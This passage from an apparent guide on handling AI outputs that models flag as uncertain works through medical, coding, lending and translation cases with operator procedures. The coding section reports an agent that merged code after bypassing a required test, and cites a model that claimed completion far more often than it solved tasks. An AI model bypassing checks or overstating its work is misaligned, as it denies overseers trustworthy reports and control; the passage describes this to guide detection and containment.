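The share of cases sent to review also depends on how success is defined. When the agent had to avoid serious procedural errors as well, the average share across all systems and targets rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. The main test counts every failure equally, but the method lets an operator add a separate limit on severe losses.

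The retailer could test its own policy in the same way. Suppose it wants 98% of outputs to be correct after review, sends every flagged output to a reviewer, and has measured that its reviewers miss 5% of the faults they see. On 2,000 held-out outputs with the usual error rates, the estimated reliability is 98.8% and the lower bound is about 98.3%, so the policy passes. On only 375 outputs, the estimate is almost the same, but the lower bound drops to 97.4% and the policy fails. The retailer can recalculate the result from the saved records if it later hires better reviewers, but it has to run the test again if it changes the model.

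### Four hard cases

The ordering questions have different answers in each of the following cases.

| | Medical question | Merged code | Loan application | Translated descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has it already happened? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Can the harm be undone? | Perhaps not | Usually, before release | Partly | Yes, except for safety text |
| Is there an independent check? | A drug reference | The bypassed test | The applicant's documents | Numbers, units and model names |
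| How long can the user wait? | Minutes | Not at all | Days | Weeks |
| Is a competent reviewer free? | Rarely | Usually | Yes | For some of the text |

### A medical question to a chatbot

A woman asks a health chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood pressure tablets, and the model flags its answer. The operator's software should:

1. Check the question for signs of an emergency and, if there are any, send a prewritten message at once.
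2. Look up both drugs in an approved reference and draw one new answer based on it.
3. Deliver that answer only if a separate check finds that the reference supports it.
4. Otherwise, pass the question to a pharmacist if one can reply within minutes.
5. If nobody can, withhold the answer, show her the relevant passage from the reference, and tell her to ask a pharmacist before taking the drugs together.

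Unflagged answers should also go through the emergency check and be compared with the reference, because *Grading the Graders* rules out relying on a self-check for clinical advice.

This much caution may withhold a great deal of good advice. In *Approval Integrity and Recovery in LLM Answer Publication*, a 2026 study, a model compared 900 answers directly with the evidence for them. This check reduced the share of published answers with unsupported content from 33.6% to 9.3%, but it also withheld a third of the answers that were fully supported. A woman who gets no answer may take both drugs. Showing her the reference reduces that risk only if she reads and understands it. The operator therefore needs to find out what people do after the chatbot declines to answer.

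The operator should also test whether the flag responds to evidence. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes such a test for a system that proposes diagnoses. In some runs the researchers withheld the patient's history, and in others they replaced disease-confirming results with normal ones. They measured the system's confidence each time. If the chatbot is just as confident without the drug reference as with it, its flag is of little use for this purpose.

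### A coding agent that bypassed a test

A coding agent merges a change into a company's main codebase and then admits that it bypassed a required test. The company should:

1. Block the release of the change and suspend the agent's permission to merge.
2. Run the bypassed test on the merged code, somewhere the agent can't interfere with it.
3. Have an engineer repair or reverse the change if the test fails, and review it even if the test passes.
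4. Search the agent's earlier merges for the same bypass.
5. Change the merging software so that it refuses any change that hasn't passed the test.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, argues that an agent's report should only mark work as ready for checking, and independent evidence should decide whether it is complete. Jarmak describes one set of experiments in which a model submitted work in every trial but solved the task in only 44% of them. Jarmak also distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one that can stop the change. The bypassed test evidently couldn't stop anything, and the last step corrects that.

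Colleagues may build on the faulty code while the test runs. Software could prevent this by reversing the merge within seconds, but automatic reversal is reasonable only if the company hasn't released the change and no later work depends on it. A reversal is itself an untested change, and if the merge closed a security hole or altered a database, undoing it could do more damage than the bypass did.

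Companies seem to be growing more cautious about relying on automated checks alone. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. The share that let some changes go live without human review if they passed automated evaluation, or were preparing to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. Such a large fall in one month may partly reflect differences in who answered.

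### A loan decision

A lender's model recommends declining an application and flags its own recommendation. The lender should:

1. Hold the decision, and tell the applicant that a person will decide and by what date.
2. Compare the income and debts that the model used with the applicant's documents, and ask for anything missing.
3. Run the assessment again only if this check changes the information.
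4. Give the case to a loan officer who has the authority to approve it, and who records a view before seeing the model's.
5. If the deadline passes, give the case to another officer. The software should never decline the application by default.

Resampling a flagged loan decision without new information would be a mistake. If the model approves the loan on one sample and declines it on the next, resampling until the flag disappears leaves the outcome to chance. It also hides the disagreement between samples, which is a good reason for a person to review the application.

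A serious objection from applicants is that those with unusual circumstances will wait longer through no fault of their own. Suppose an unflagged decision takes one day and a review takes ten. If the model flags its decisions for 40% of applicants with short credit histories and 10% of everyone else, the first group waits 4.6 days on average and the second 1.9. Some applicants will give up. Confidential Guardian describes a hypothetical lender that wanted this outcome.

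Accepting the model's recommendation would be faster for these applicants but would expose them to its least reliable decisions. It would be better to shorten the review and track waiting times, withdrawals and approvals for each group. The lender should also send its officers a random sample of unflagged refusals. This would catch some of the model's confident mistakes and show whether flagged applicants are harder to assess.

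### A batch of 50,000 translations

The retailer has a model translate 50,000 product descriptions into Spanish. If the model flags them at the same rates as the assistant's answers, there will be 4,375 flags, of which 2,000 are true. Reviewing them all would cost $17,500 and take about 292 hours. But if a clumsy or slightly wrong description costs the retailer only $2 on average, publishing the 2,000 flagged faults would cost $4,000. Silent logging is therefore the better response for most of the text, though not for warnings about voltage, allergens or small parts. The retailer should:

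1. Translate a random 300 descriptions first, have a translator read them all, and correct the glossary that the model works from.
2. Translate the rest, use software to compare numbers, units and model names with the originals, and retry any that don't match once.
3. Have a person read every safety warning, flagged or not.
4. Group the remaining flags by cause, and retranslate a whole group when its descriptions share a mistake.
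5. Publish the ordinary text in stages with the flags logged, and hold back any product whose safety warning nobody has approved.

This plan's weak point is the $2 average, which treats each fault as a separate small loss. If the model translates "refurbished" as "new" on 3,000 pages, the retailer has one large legal problem. The flag may not catch a mistake the model makes so consistently.

Reading the first 300 descriptions in full, which costs $1,200, is the main protection against this. A mistake that affects 1% of the descriptions has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of that size, but one that affects only 50 of the 50,000 has a 26% chance. The retailer should therefore also search all the descriptions for the few words that would be expensive to get wrong, such as "refurbished", and check how the model translated them.
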